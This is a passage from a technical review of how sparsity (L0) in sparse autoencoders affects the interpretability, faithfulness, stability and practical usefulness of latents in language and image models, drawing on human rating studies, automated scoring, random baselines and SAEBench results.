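Rajamanoharan and colleagues came closer to testing L0. They picked 81 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, 27 each with an L0 near 20, 75 and 150. Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it mostly had a single meaning. But they reported the 405 ratings only by SAE design, not by L0, and the three designs (JumpReLU, TopK and Gated) were rated about the same. With 135 ratings at each L0 level, a comparison between levels could have detected a difference of about 12 percentage points.

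The study used the method of an earlier study of Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. In the earlier study, researchers rated 342 latents from Gated and ordinary L1 SAEs on a scale from 0 to 2. The Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average. That difference could be due to chance, and the researchers compared SAE designs rather than L0 levels.

Another kind of test measures how well people do a task instead of asking for their opinions. In word intrusion, people try to pick out the one word that doesn't belong in a group of related words. Researchers devised this test in 2009 for topic models and later applied it to sparse word vectors. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted it to latents. The reader sees four short texts on which a latent fires, with the relevant tokens highlighted,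 and one on which it doesn't, with random tokens highlighted.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs trained on a small language model. They found the outsider 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This rose to 78% when the texts came from the top tenth of the latent's activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. So a reader can make sense of most of these latents without a description. But every SAE in the study had 32 active latents per token, so we can't tell whether a different L0 would have helped.

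### How a language model scores a latent

Since people can rate only a few hundred latents, researchers usually use language models instead. To compute an automated interpretability score, they show a language model some texts on which a latent fires and ask it to describe the latent. They then give a language model the description and new texts, and ask it to predict where the latent fires. The score measures how well the predictions match the latent's actual behaviour.

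Versions of the score differ in what the model has to predict. Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to predict the strength of each latent on 540 tokens and computed the correlation with the true strengths. In SAEBench, the model predicts only whether the latent fires anywhere in a text. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the SAEBench score as the share of texts for which the model answers correctly. If half the texts activate the latent, guessing gives a score of 0.5.

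Language models can be reasonable substitutes for human readers on the outsider test. When Paulo and Belrose gave their test to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its accuracy on each latent had a rank correlation of 0.85 with their own. Two people who took the test on a smaller set of latents agreed about as closely, with a correlation of 0.87. These results don't necessarily extend to tests that also depend on a written description.

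Rajamanoharan and colleagues had Gemini Flash make its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the description, without showing it the true values again. A description that fits only those texts would therefore score well. They computed this score for 154 SAEs at five or six levels of sparsity, but their averages combine SAEs with very different L0 values.

### What happens to the score as L0 rises

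Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest comparison in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*. They trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and scored them by the share of correct answers. In both designs, the SAE with 128 active latents per token scored lower than the one with 32. This supports the usual assumption that a lower L0 makes latents easier to describe.

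They also trained a single SAE for every number of active latents up to 128. For each token, let $\hat{x}_j$ be the reconstruction from the $j$ strongest latents alone. The training loss is the average error over all these reconstructions:

$$\frac{1}{128}\sum_{j=1}^{128}\|x-\hat{x}_j\|^2$$

An ordinary TopK SAE with $k = 128$ is trained only to make the full sum of its 128 active latents accurate, so it can use latents that make sense only in combination. The new loss also requires the strongest latent to be a good approximation by itself, then the strongest two together, and so on. The resulting SAE scored almost the same with 128 active latents as with 32, and it reconstructed activations at least as well as the SAEs trained for a single level. So although the ordinary SAEs scored lower at 128, having more active latents doesn't have to lower the scores.

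This success may also come from averaging the score over latents. The average latent fires on a share of tokens equal to L0 divided by the width, about 0.2% here. Balagansky and colleagues report that most latents in their SAE fire less often than in ordinary SAEs, so a few must fire much more often to keep the average the same. The averaged score gives these few very little weight, even though a reader would see them constantly. The study also covers only one model, and Balagansky and colleagues say user studies are still needed.

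Gao and colleagues used a kind of description that takes less compute and needs no language model. For each text that activated a latent, they found the shortest ending that still activated it, then checked which tokens in that ending they could replace without switching the latent off. This gave them a set of token patterns, with gaps for the replaceable tokens. They measured precision (how often the latent fires where a pattern matches) and recall (how many of its firings the patterns cover). On GPT-2 Small, the patterns generally fitted best when the SAE had many latents in total but few active at a time.

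The trend does not hold for very dense codes. With 2,048 latents and 512 active, the patterns fitted well on average because many latents fired almost everywhere, which is easy to predict. SAE design also matters. At a similar L0, TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision.

To study what latents do to the model's output, Gao and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured how widely the effect spread over the possible next tokens, at the current position and later ones. A higher L0 was better because each latent affected fewer tokens, but the trend reversed at 512 active latents, close to the 768 dimensions of the activation. Single latents also detected known concepts better as L0 rose, with the same reversal. Within the normal range, a lower L0 made it easier to describe when a latent fires but harder to describe what it does.

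### Why rare latents score well

At a fixed width, halving L0 halves how often the average latent fires. This would raise automated scores even if the latents' meanings became no clearer, because text that activates a rarely firing latent is easier to tell apart from random text.

Gao and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where the description "the word 'stop'" gets a high score. Suppose the unit fires on one in ten uses of "stop", and the test uses ten texts on which it fires and ten random ones. The random texts will rarely contain "stop", so the description is right on nearly all twenty. On ordinary text, nine out of ten predictions that the unit will fire would be wrong. Gao and colleagues add that this problem gets worse as units become sparser and more specific.

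One remedy is to write new texts that fit the description and check whether the latent fires on them. Most new texts containing "stop" would not activate the latent, which would expose the mistake. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes this approach as complementary to the usual score.

A description can also score highly while missing one of a latent's meanings. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on 0.01% of tokens. It has a 90% chance of never firing in a random sample of 1,000 tokens, and then any description looks perfect if the judge always predicts "no". Adding texts on which the latent does fire helps only partly. If a tenth of its firings are about Los Angeles and half the test texts activate it, a description that mentions only Socrates can still be right 95% of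 the time.

The outsider test has a similar weakness. With the same latent, all four activating texts would be about Socrates 66% of the time, and the outsider would be obvious. Another 29% of the time, exactly one of the four would be about Los Angeles, leaving a 50% chance of picking the outsider from the two odd texts. Overall accuracy would be about 80%, which Paulo and Belrose would class as a very high degree of interpretability.

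Tests that look at one latent at a time miss some problems. *DECODE* (2026) gives the example of two latents that each fire on an arbitrary subset of mathematical terms. Each seems to have a clear meaning by itself, but a reader couldn't say how they differ. Splitting produces this kind of latent, so an SAE that splits concepts needlessly could still score well on these tests.

Some evidence also suggests that latents that fire often are harder to understand. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the outsider test to a protein model, reports that almost no latent in a high-frequency group was clearly interpretable. In the SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, fewer than 0.06% of latents fired on more than a tenth of tokens, even at the highest L0. But 0.06% of 131,000 latents is about 79, and if each fires on at least a tenth of tokens,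 an average token activates at least about eight.

A score averaged over all latents can therefore differ greatly from the average score of the latents a reader sees. Suppose 1,000 latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 90%, while ten latents each fire on 20% of tokens and score 60%. The average over the dictionary is almost 90%. But an average token activates one of the rare latents and two of the frequent ones, so the latents a reader sees score only 70% on average.

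### Scoring the latents that matter most

Zhang and Wang designed a test to address several of these problems. For each latent, a judge sees three texts, one each with low, medium and high activation, and uses the latent's description to put them in order. A judge who guesses gets the order right one time in six. Every question contains texts from across the latent's range, so the judge can't do well by always giving the same answer.

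A check of the new test used 80 artificial latents, each with a correct description and a false one that swapped high and medium activation. The new test scored the correct description higher for all 80. Tests that covered only whether the latent fires did so for at most 22, because both descriptions predict firing on the same texts.

They then ranked latents by dominance, the average share of an input's total activation that a latent accounts for. In more than 600 SAEs, the judge ordered all three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The gap is small on average but larger in some designs:

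| Design | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.6% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| ReLU with L1 | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| Gated | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 58.0% |

Zhang and Wang suggest that their Gated and JumpReLU SAEs may show no gap between the latents that contribute most to the code and the others because these SAEs had a high L0. If so, a low L0 makes the top contributors harder to describe than the rest. We can't tell from this comparison, because the SAEs differed in design as well as L0. The JumpReLU latents also weren't easy to understand despite having no gap, since they scored lower than most others whether they contributed much or little.

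Zhang and Wang also found that sparser SAEs concentrate more of the activation in dominant latents. This held in 17 of the 18 groups of GPT-2 Small SAEs they compared. Part of the effect is arithmetic, since an active latent's average share is larger when 20 are active than when 100 are. They ask whether stronger sparsity breaks activations into finer concepts or mainly suppresses the weaker latents.

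### Human labels as the standard

Another way to avoid written descriptions is to compare latents with concepts that people have already labelled. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using bird photographs labelled with attributes such as bill shape and everyday scenes labelled with objects. For each label, they picked up to three latents that together best predicted it, computed the F1 score, and subtracted the score of an untrained SAE.

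They also made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted breast. If the matched latents represent these attributes, going from the first image to the second should switch on the latents for "spotted" and switch off those for "plain".

Klotz and colleagues tested TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents, allowing 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 to be active per image. On the bird photographs, the latents matched the labels best with 16 or 32 active, and much less well with 64 or 128. On the everyday scenes, the match was about equally good from 8 to 32 and then declined. Results on the edited scenes were best at 32, while results on the edited birds tended to be better at smaller numbers but were less consistent. Overall, reducing the number of active latents to about 32 helped, but going below 16 brought no clear benefit and worsened the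 match on the bird photographs.

The best number of active latents may depend on the labels. The bird photographs have 32 labelled attributes on average, so a code with eight active latents can hardly give each attribute its own. The scoring also disadvantages dense codes because it counts any activation above zero as firing. With 128 of 1,024 latents active, the average latent fires on an eighth of all images, and even very weak firing counts as a false alarm if the image lacks the attribute.

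Labels are also an imperfect guide to what people would understand. The latents matched to "orange upperparts" also fired on birds with orange underparts. Those activations count as errors in the score, but a person could easily understand a latent for orange plumage. Conversely, a latent that matched "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes in general, including one with no visible ball.

Even so, this method distinguishes trained SAEs from untrained ones, which many scores fail to do. When Klotz and colleagues replaced trained SAEs with untrained ones, the match with human labels fell clearly, but an existing measure of whether latents have a single meaning hardly changed. The automated interpretability score may be similarly insensitive, since partly random SAEs scored 0.87 in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, against 0.90 for trained ones.

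### Reading the whole list

Zhang and Wang argue that an explanation needs few active latents even if every latent has one clear meaning, because people can't take in and use an explanation with a thousand terms. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on people, and it doesn't settle whether 30 active latents are better than 100. None of the rater studies ran the direct test, which would be to show people longer and shorter lists of active latents for the same inputs and ask them to predict the model's output or spot its mistakes.

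A shorter list of latents can be easier to use even if each latent is harder to understand. For example, if readers understand 70% of latents at an L0 of 20 and 80% at an L0 of 150, the short list has 6 entries they can't explain and the long one has 30. But the short list also leaves out more of the activation, and readers can't see what is missing.

Readers can skip many of the active latents when a few account for most of the effect on the model's output. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured how evenly the active latents share the effect on the correct next token. They calculated how many equally important latents would give the same spread, and divided that by the number of active latents. This ratio rose with L0 in every design. For example, if 20 active latents are equivalent to 8 equally important ones, 100 are equivalent to more than 40. The number of latents a reader can't skip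 therefore grows faster than the number of active latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about the quality of the latents from this result.

Entries can also look more different than they are. Zhang and Wang found two latents in an SAE for a small language model, one that fires on "the" and one that fires on possessives such as "whose". Adding either latent's direction to the model's activations had almost the same effect on the output, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 between the two effects. A reader would still take them for separate concepts, because they rarely fire together. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. Sharding keeps L0 low because usually only one such latent fires at a time, but the reader learns about the grammatical context and may miss what the latents have in common.

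Gao and colleagues came closest to testing a whole code. They used their token patterns to predict the value of every latent, rebuilt GPT-2 Small's activations from those predictions, and measured how well the model then predicted text. Both errors in the descriptions and information missing from the code make the model's predictions worse. Wider SAEs with fewer active latents did best. This is the strongest evidence that a sparser code is easier to understand as a whole, but it applies only to descriptions made of short token patterns, which can't express a topic or a tone.

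It is harder to reproduce a code from descriptions in ordinary language and run the network on the result. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that predicting 100,000 latents on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000. Paulo and Belrose tried a version of this method in earlier work, with mostly negative results. A language model can thus have good descriptions of many single latents and still not reproduce the code accurately enough to run the network on it.

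With the SAE of Balagansky and colleagues, explanations don't have to be the same length for every reader. Its strongest latents must give a good approximation by themselves, so a reader could start with the top ten and read further only if the explanation seems incomplete.

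## Does a sparse, readable code show what the model has learned?

A code can be faithful to a model's behaviour without being faithful to its variables. It is faithful to the behaviour if the model predicts text as well from the code's reconstruction of an activation as from the original activation. It is faithful to the variables if its latents match the quantities the model computes with.

### How much of the model's behaviour survives

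The usual measure of preserved behaviour is loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal next-token loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2 Small. The model's normal loss on their test text was 3.139, and an SAE with an L0 of 69 raised it by 0.145. If zeros reduced the model to guessing evenly among its 50,257 tokens, a loss of 10.8, this SAE would recover 98% of the loss. But a rise of 0.145 lowers the probability the model gives the correct next token by about 13% on (geometric) average.

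For a given design and width, loss recovered generally falls as L0 falls, gradually at first and then steeply. In the SAEs of Braun and colleagues, the loss began to rise sharply once L0 dropped below about 50. A sparser code of the same kind is therefore less faithful to the network's behaviour.

The part of an activation that the SAE leaves out is the error vector, $x - \hat{x}$. L0 doesn't count it, so an explanation with 20 active latents has 20 parts that a reader can look up, plus an error that nobody has described. Braun and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant share of some causal effects passed through the error instead of the latents. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error vector. They concluded that the other half contains fewer features that an SAE has yet to learn. Larger and smaller SAEs also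 reconstructed mostly the same passages poorly, so widening the dictionary may not eliminate the error.

Two codes with the same L0 and the same reconstruction error can still preserve different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves this with activations made of two numbers. One reconstruction distorts the first number and the other distorts the second by the same amount, so each preserves a different variable better. Deshpande then trained pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 Small with an L0 of about 31. One SAE in each pair had an extra training term to preserve what linear probes could read from the activations. This SAE distorted those readings about 11% less, with no increase in reconstruction error, but did worse on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Whether such a code is more faithful depends on which variables the model uses, and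 neither L0 nor reconstruction error measures that.

### Training for the same outputs

Reconstruction error weights each part of an activation by its size, whether or not the model uses it. Braun and colleagues therefore trained SAEs end to end, on the model's output. They froze the model, passed the reconstruction through its remaining layers, and compared the resulting next-token probabilities $\hat{y}$ with the original ones $y$:

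$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i z_i$$

The first term, the KL divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The second is an L1 penalty. A variant adds the reconstruction error at all later layers, which encourages the model to process the reconstruction as it would process the original. The three SAEs below have similar effects on the model's loss:

| What the SAE must reproduce | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
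|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at its own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAE trained only on the output needed 40% as many active latents as the ordinary SAE. Much of the ordinary SAE's code evidently represents parts of the activation that matter little to the next token. The ordinary SAE's latents were also closer to their nearest neighbours, which suggests more feature splitting.

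But the output-only SAE, which had the sparsest code of the three, was the least faithful to how the model reaches its output. The model's predictions were as good with its reconstruction as with the ordinary SAE's, but the activations at every later layer differed much more from the originals. The output-only SAE may have found another route to the same answer, for instance by exploiting a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else. Its latents also weren't robust across random seeds. The variant kept the later activations about as close to the originals as the ordinary SAE did, but it had nine more active latents than the output-only SAE. The variant is the better choice for understanding the computation, despite its higher L0.

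### Sparse codes of networks that have learned nothing

If an SAE's latents reflect what a model has learned, an SAE trained on an untrained model should give much worse results. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, in some versions keeping the trained token embeddings (the input vectors that represent each token). They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on the activations and had a language model describe and score 100 latents from each SAE.

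In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different input each time. In the smallest models, the random versions scored clearly lower than the trained ones. This fits what Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model, where automated scores separated trained from random weights.

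A random network can yield a readable sparse code because its input is already sparse. Suppose that the input is $x = Dz$, where $D$ holds some directions and $z$ has only a few non-zero entries. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse code $z$ is the same, and an SAE may be able to find it. Random networks may also create sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed data through a small random network, they found almost equally sparse codes for the outputs whether the input was sparse or pure noise.

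The codes still differed in content. Latents from random networks mostly fired on one or a few particular tokens at every layer, whereas those from trained networks fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers. Token identity is present in a random network's activations, so a latent for it is faithful to what the network represents. But such a latent isn't evidence of anything learned, and the interpretability score doesn't distinguish it from one that is.

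Scores based on known concepts are better at distinguishing trained models from random ones. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on two trained image models and on a randomly weighted copy of one of them. Some SAEs reconstructed the random model's activations well, explaining up to 92% of the variance. But classifiers for anatomy that used these codes scored only 0.61 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers that used the trained models' original activations scored about 0.91, and the best sparse codes for those models retained at least 90% of that. This is good evidence that reconstruction can't show whether a model has learned anything. It is weaker evidence on whether the SAEs found the models' variables, because any classifier would do worse with a random model's activations, sparse or not.

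Wesp and colleagues also scored how consistently a latent's top images showed the same organs. The random model's best latents scored 0.04 to 0.20, depending on the SAE's settings. One trained model scored 0.36 to 0.71, but the other scored 0.04 to 0.39, which overlaps the random model's range.

### SAEs with random parts

Randomising the SAE instead of the model tests how much the scores depend on the directions an SAE learns. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial data in which 3,200 features with random directions shared 100 dimensions, and an average of 20 were active at once. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data.

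When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, which shows that they were recoverable in that setting. BatchTopK recovered only 3 out of 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly. When some features were much more common than others, as in language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones. The correct L0 therefore does not guarantee correct latents.

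The second half of the paper uses real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B. It compares ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Random decoder.** The latents' directions are random and stay fixed. The SAE learns only when each latent fires and how strongly.
- **Nearly random decoder.** The directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
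- **Random encoder.** The readings that determine when a latent fires are random and stay fixed. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Probing here uses only the best latent for each concept. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing the language it associates with Paris.

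| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues' baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for trained SAEs. From this and the results above, they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that high scores on the standard metrics don't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

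Saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs overstates the results. The headline figures are for the best baseline on each score, which is the random decoder for probing (0.69, against 0.72 for trained SAEs) and the nearly random decoder for editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every score. Across three layers in two models, with three training runs each, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

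Both decoder baselines are also partly trained. Their encoders learn freely, so a latent can learn to fire on a real concept even if its direction is random, and the interpretability score depends only on when a latent fires. The nearly random decoder can also turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to the starting direction. Two random directions in this space are nearly perpendicular. With a random encoder, which can't learn what to respond to, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

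Even so, the criticism of the scores largely holds. When Korznikov and colleagues required a similarity of 0.95 with the starting point, which leaves much less room to learn, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. In a dictionary of 73,728 latents, some will match a given concept by chance. An SAE therefore has to beat such baselines clearly before its scores count as evidence of learned features. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

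A latent can have a causal effect on the output without being a simple variable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's next-token scores. Few latents pushed the output in one consistent direction. Latents for facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects that varied along a few directions. Latents involved in copying or in following a rule from the prompt mostly had scattered effects, which makes sense because the right output depends on the word to be copied. Such a latent might still be faithful, but a reader can't learn what it does from a description of when it fires.

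### Same data, different latents

If an SAE found the model's own variables, a second training run should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder and once by decoder. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The SAEs shared 42% of their latents on Pythia 160M, but only 30% on Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 latents.

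Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these were easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, but the latent paired with it in another SAE was unrelated. A readable latent may therefore reflect only one of many ways to divide up the activations.

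Sparser codes did better on this test. The share of common latents fell when Paulo and Belrose allowed more active latents or used wider dictionaries, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK's sharp cut-off makes training more likely to end up in different local minima.

Stability doesn't prove that latents are correct, however, because two SAEs can agree by making the same mistake. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that an SAE mixes correlated features when its L0 is too low, and the correlations in the data are the same for every seed. L1 penalties likewise reward absorption in every run.

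Latents that don't recur across SAEs seem to matter less to the model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many recurred in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none, with few in between. The recurring latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and the others on 0.18%. To allow for this difference in firing rate, the experimenters removed four non-recurring latents for every recurring one. Removing the recurring latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more.

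The two groups also had different kinds of descriptions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones. Descriptions of stable latents were more often about phrases, grammar or meaning. GPT-5 could correctly identify a latent's group from its description alone 88% of the time.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable latents aren't noise, because together they span a similar region of activation space in every run. Each SAE divides that region differently, much as two maps of a town can use grids at different angles. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked about as well on another. The overlap between the regions is weaker evidence, because their effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space, and even a random region of that size would contain most of any given direction.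 If the account is right, the network may represent something there that has no preferred set of single directions, in which case there would be no correct set of latents to find.

Part of the instability comes from the way researchers train SAEs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a method that works out the best sparse code for each activation during training instead of relying on an encoder's quick estimate. Its dictionaries agreed better across seeds than those of existing SAEs, on both language and vision models. Researchers may also stop training too early, because the reconstruction error they usually plot can level off while the latents are still largely arbitrary. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small model that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, when the dictionaries were no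 more alike than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, 2.4 times the random level.

### Latents that are active on most tokens

Most SAEs contain a few latents that fire on a large share of tokens. These latents may represent information that is relevant to every token, such as its position in the text. But they look like failures if we assume that features are sparse, and some training methods penalise them.

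Latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents with opposite directions to represent a variable that moves above and below its average. One of the two is active on nearly every token. If a model has 30 such variables and the SAE can use only 20 latents per token, the SAE has to omit or merge some of them, no matter how wide its dictionary is.

The evidence from SAEs trained with different seeds is ambiguous. Paulo and Belrose found that rare latents were the least likely to recur across seeds, but that many latents without a counterpart fired more often than those that every SAE shared. Frequently active latents might differ between seeds because they are artefacts, or because a group of dense variables can be split into directions in several equally good ways.

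In a more direct test in 2025, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the directions covered by the dense latents from a model's activations and trained new SAEs on what was left. If dense latents were a by-product of training, new ones should have appeared, but few did. Many of the original ones came in opposite pairs, and some tracked position in the text, parts of speech or the model's uncertainty about the next token. This is fairly strong evidence that many dense latents represent real signals, although it doesn't show that each one is a single variable. Penalising them would lower L0 and make the code less faithful.

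### Do good variables have to be sparse?

Some critics of SAEs go further and argue that the variables a network computes with are usually not sparse. They imagine a model that draws animals. Its early layers turn a request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw whatever the numbers describe. All fifty matter for every drawing. An SAE trained on the later layers might learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant" and, with a wider dictionary, "fat giraffe". Each latent would be easy to understand and only one would fire at a time, but the later layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. They would draw a unicorn if someone set the fifty numbers to describe one, even if the model had never seen one.

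According to this argument, good summary variables can vary independently of one another. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and volume, for example, because either can take any value regardless of the other. Fifty variables with two values each can describe $2^{50}$ animals, about a quadrillion, whereas a code with one latent per animal would need as many latents as there are animals. A sparse code would then describe the things in the data rather than the variables the network uses to summarise them.

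Defenders of SAEs reply that a language model does a huge number of different things but only a few at a time. It may need fifty numbers to describe an animal, others for the grammar of a Latin sentence and others for a piece of computer code. Giving every number its own dimension would take more dimensions than the model has, and most would be unused on any given text. Superposition lets the model reuse the same dimensions in different contexts. On this view, the variables for one task can combine freely and all be active together, but each is still inactive on most text. Training an SAE on all kinds of text also favors learning these variables, because its dictionary has no room for separate entries for a thousand animals along with everything else.

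The reply is plausible for language models, but it works only if L0 is high enough. An SAE that can use 20 latents per token can't represent fifty variables that are all active at once, so it will tend to learn combinations of them, such as kinds of animal. An SAE that can use 100 could represent all fifty, although a sparsity penalty would still favour the combinations. The pressure for a low L0 therefore works against the limited width of the dictionary, which favours learning the network's variables.

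The unicorn example suggests a test that could distinguish between the two accounts in a real model. Researchers could set several latents to a combination that never occurs in the training text and check whether the model responds as expected from their separate meanings. If the latents are the model's own variables, their effects should combine sensibly even when the combination is new to both the model and the SAE. We would have no reason to expect this from latents that merely stand for common combinations in the data.

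## Do sparser codes perform better in practical tasks?

A latent can be useful even if it doesn't match one of the model's own variables. Someone who wants to detect medical text, or to make a model reply in Swahili, needs latents that work well for that task and may not care how the model computes its output. So a sparser code could be better for practical work even where it is less faithful.

### What SAEBench measures

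*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) runs the same eight tests on more than 200 SAEs. The SAEs cover seven designs, three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They were trained on one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Pythia 160M, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain differences in their scores. Three of the tests measure loss recovered, automated interpretability and absorption. The other five measure whether someone could use the latents to detect, change or remove a concept.

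SAEBench's sparse probing test has 35 yes-or-no questions from five datasets, about topics such as the language of a text or the profession of the person it describes. A classifier answers each question using only the few latents whose average values differ most between texts where the answer is yes and texts where it is no.

RAVEL tests causal editing, such as making a model place Paris in Japan without changing the city's language. It learns from labelled examples which latents to copy, then copies their values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others.

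The unlearning test is an attempt to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model. It selects latents that fire often on biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. It uses the setting that most reduces the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions while keeping accuracy on unrelated subjects above 99%. Only questions the model could answer beforehand are counted.

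Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training texts describe only male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender along with profession. The test sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how well the classifier then recognises professions when gender no longer gives the answer away:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{repaired}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

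Each $A$ is an accuracy, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier that learned to predict profession without the bias. A score of 1 means that removing the latents fully repaired the classifier.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) applies the same idea to several classes at once. If each profession has its own classifier, removing the latents for "dentist" should reduce the dentist classifier's accuracy without affecting the attorney classifier's. The score is the drop in accuracy for the targeted classifier minus the average drop for the others. For both SCR and TPP, Karvonen and colleagues focus on results from removing 20 latents, about as many as a person could check by hand.

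### Scores at different values of L0

No single L0 was best for every test on Gemma 2 2B:

| Test | L0 with the best results |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Often low |
| Loss recovered | High |
| Absorption (less is better) | High |
| RAVEL | High, above 400 |
| TPP | High, above 400 |
| SCR | Sometimes medium |
| Sparse probing | Sometimes medium |

Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They suspect RAVEL and TPP scores drop at low L0 because the SAE has to combine several concepts in each active latent, an instance of the composition problem. The contrast between interpretability and most of the other tests resembles the opposing trends that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small.

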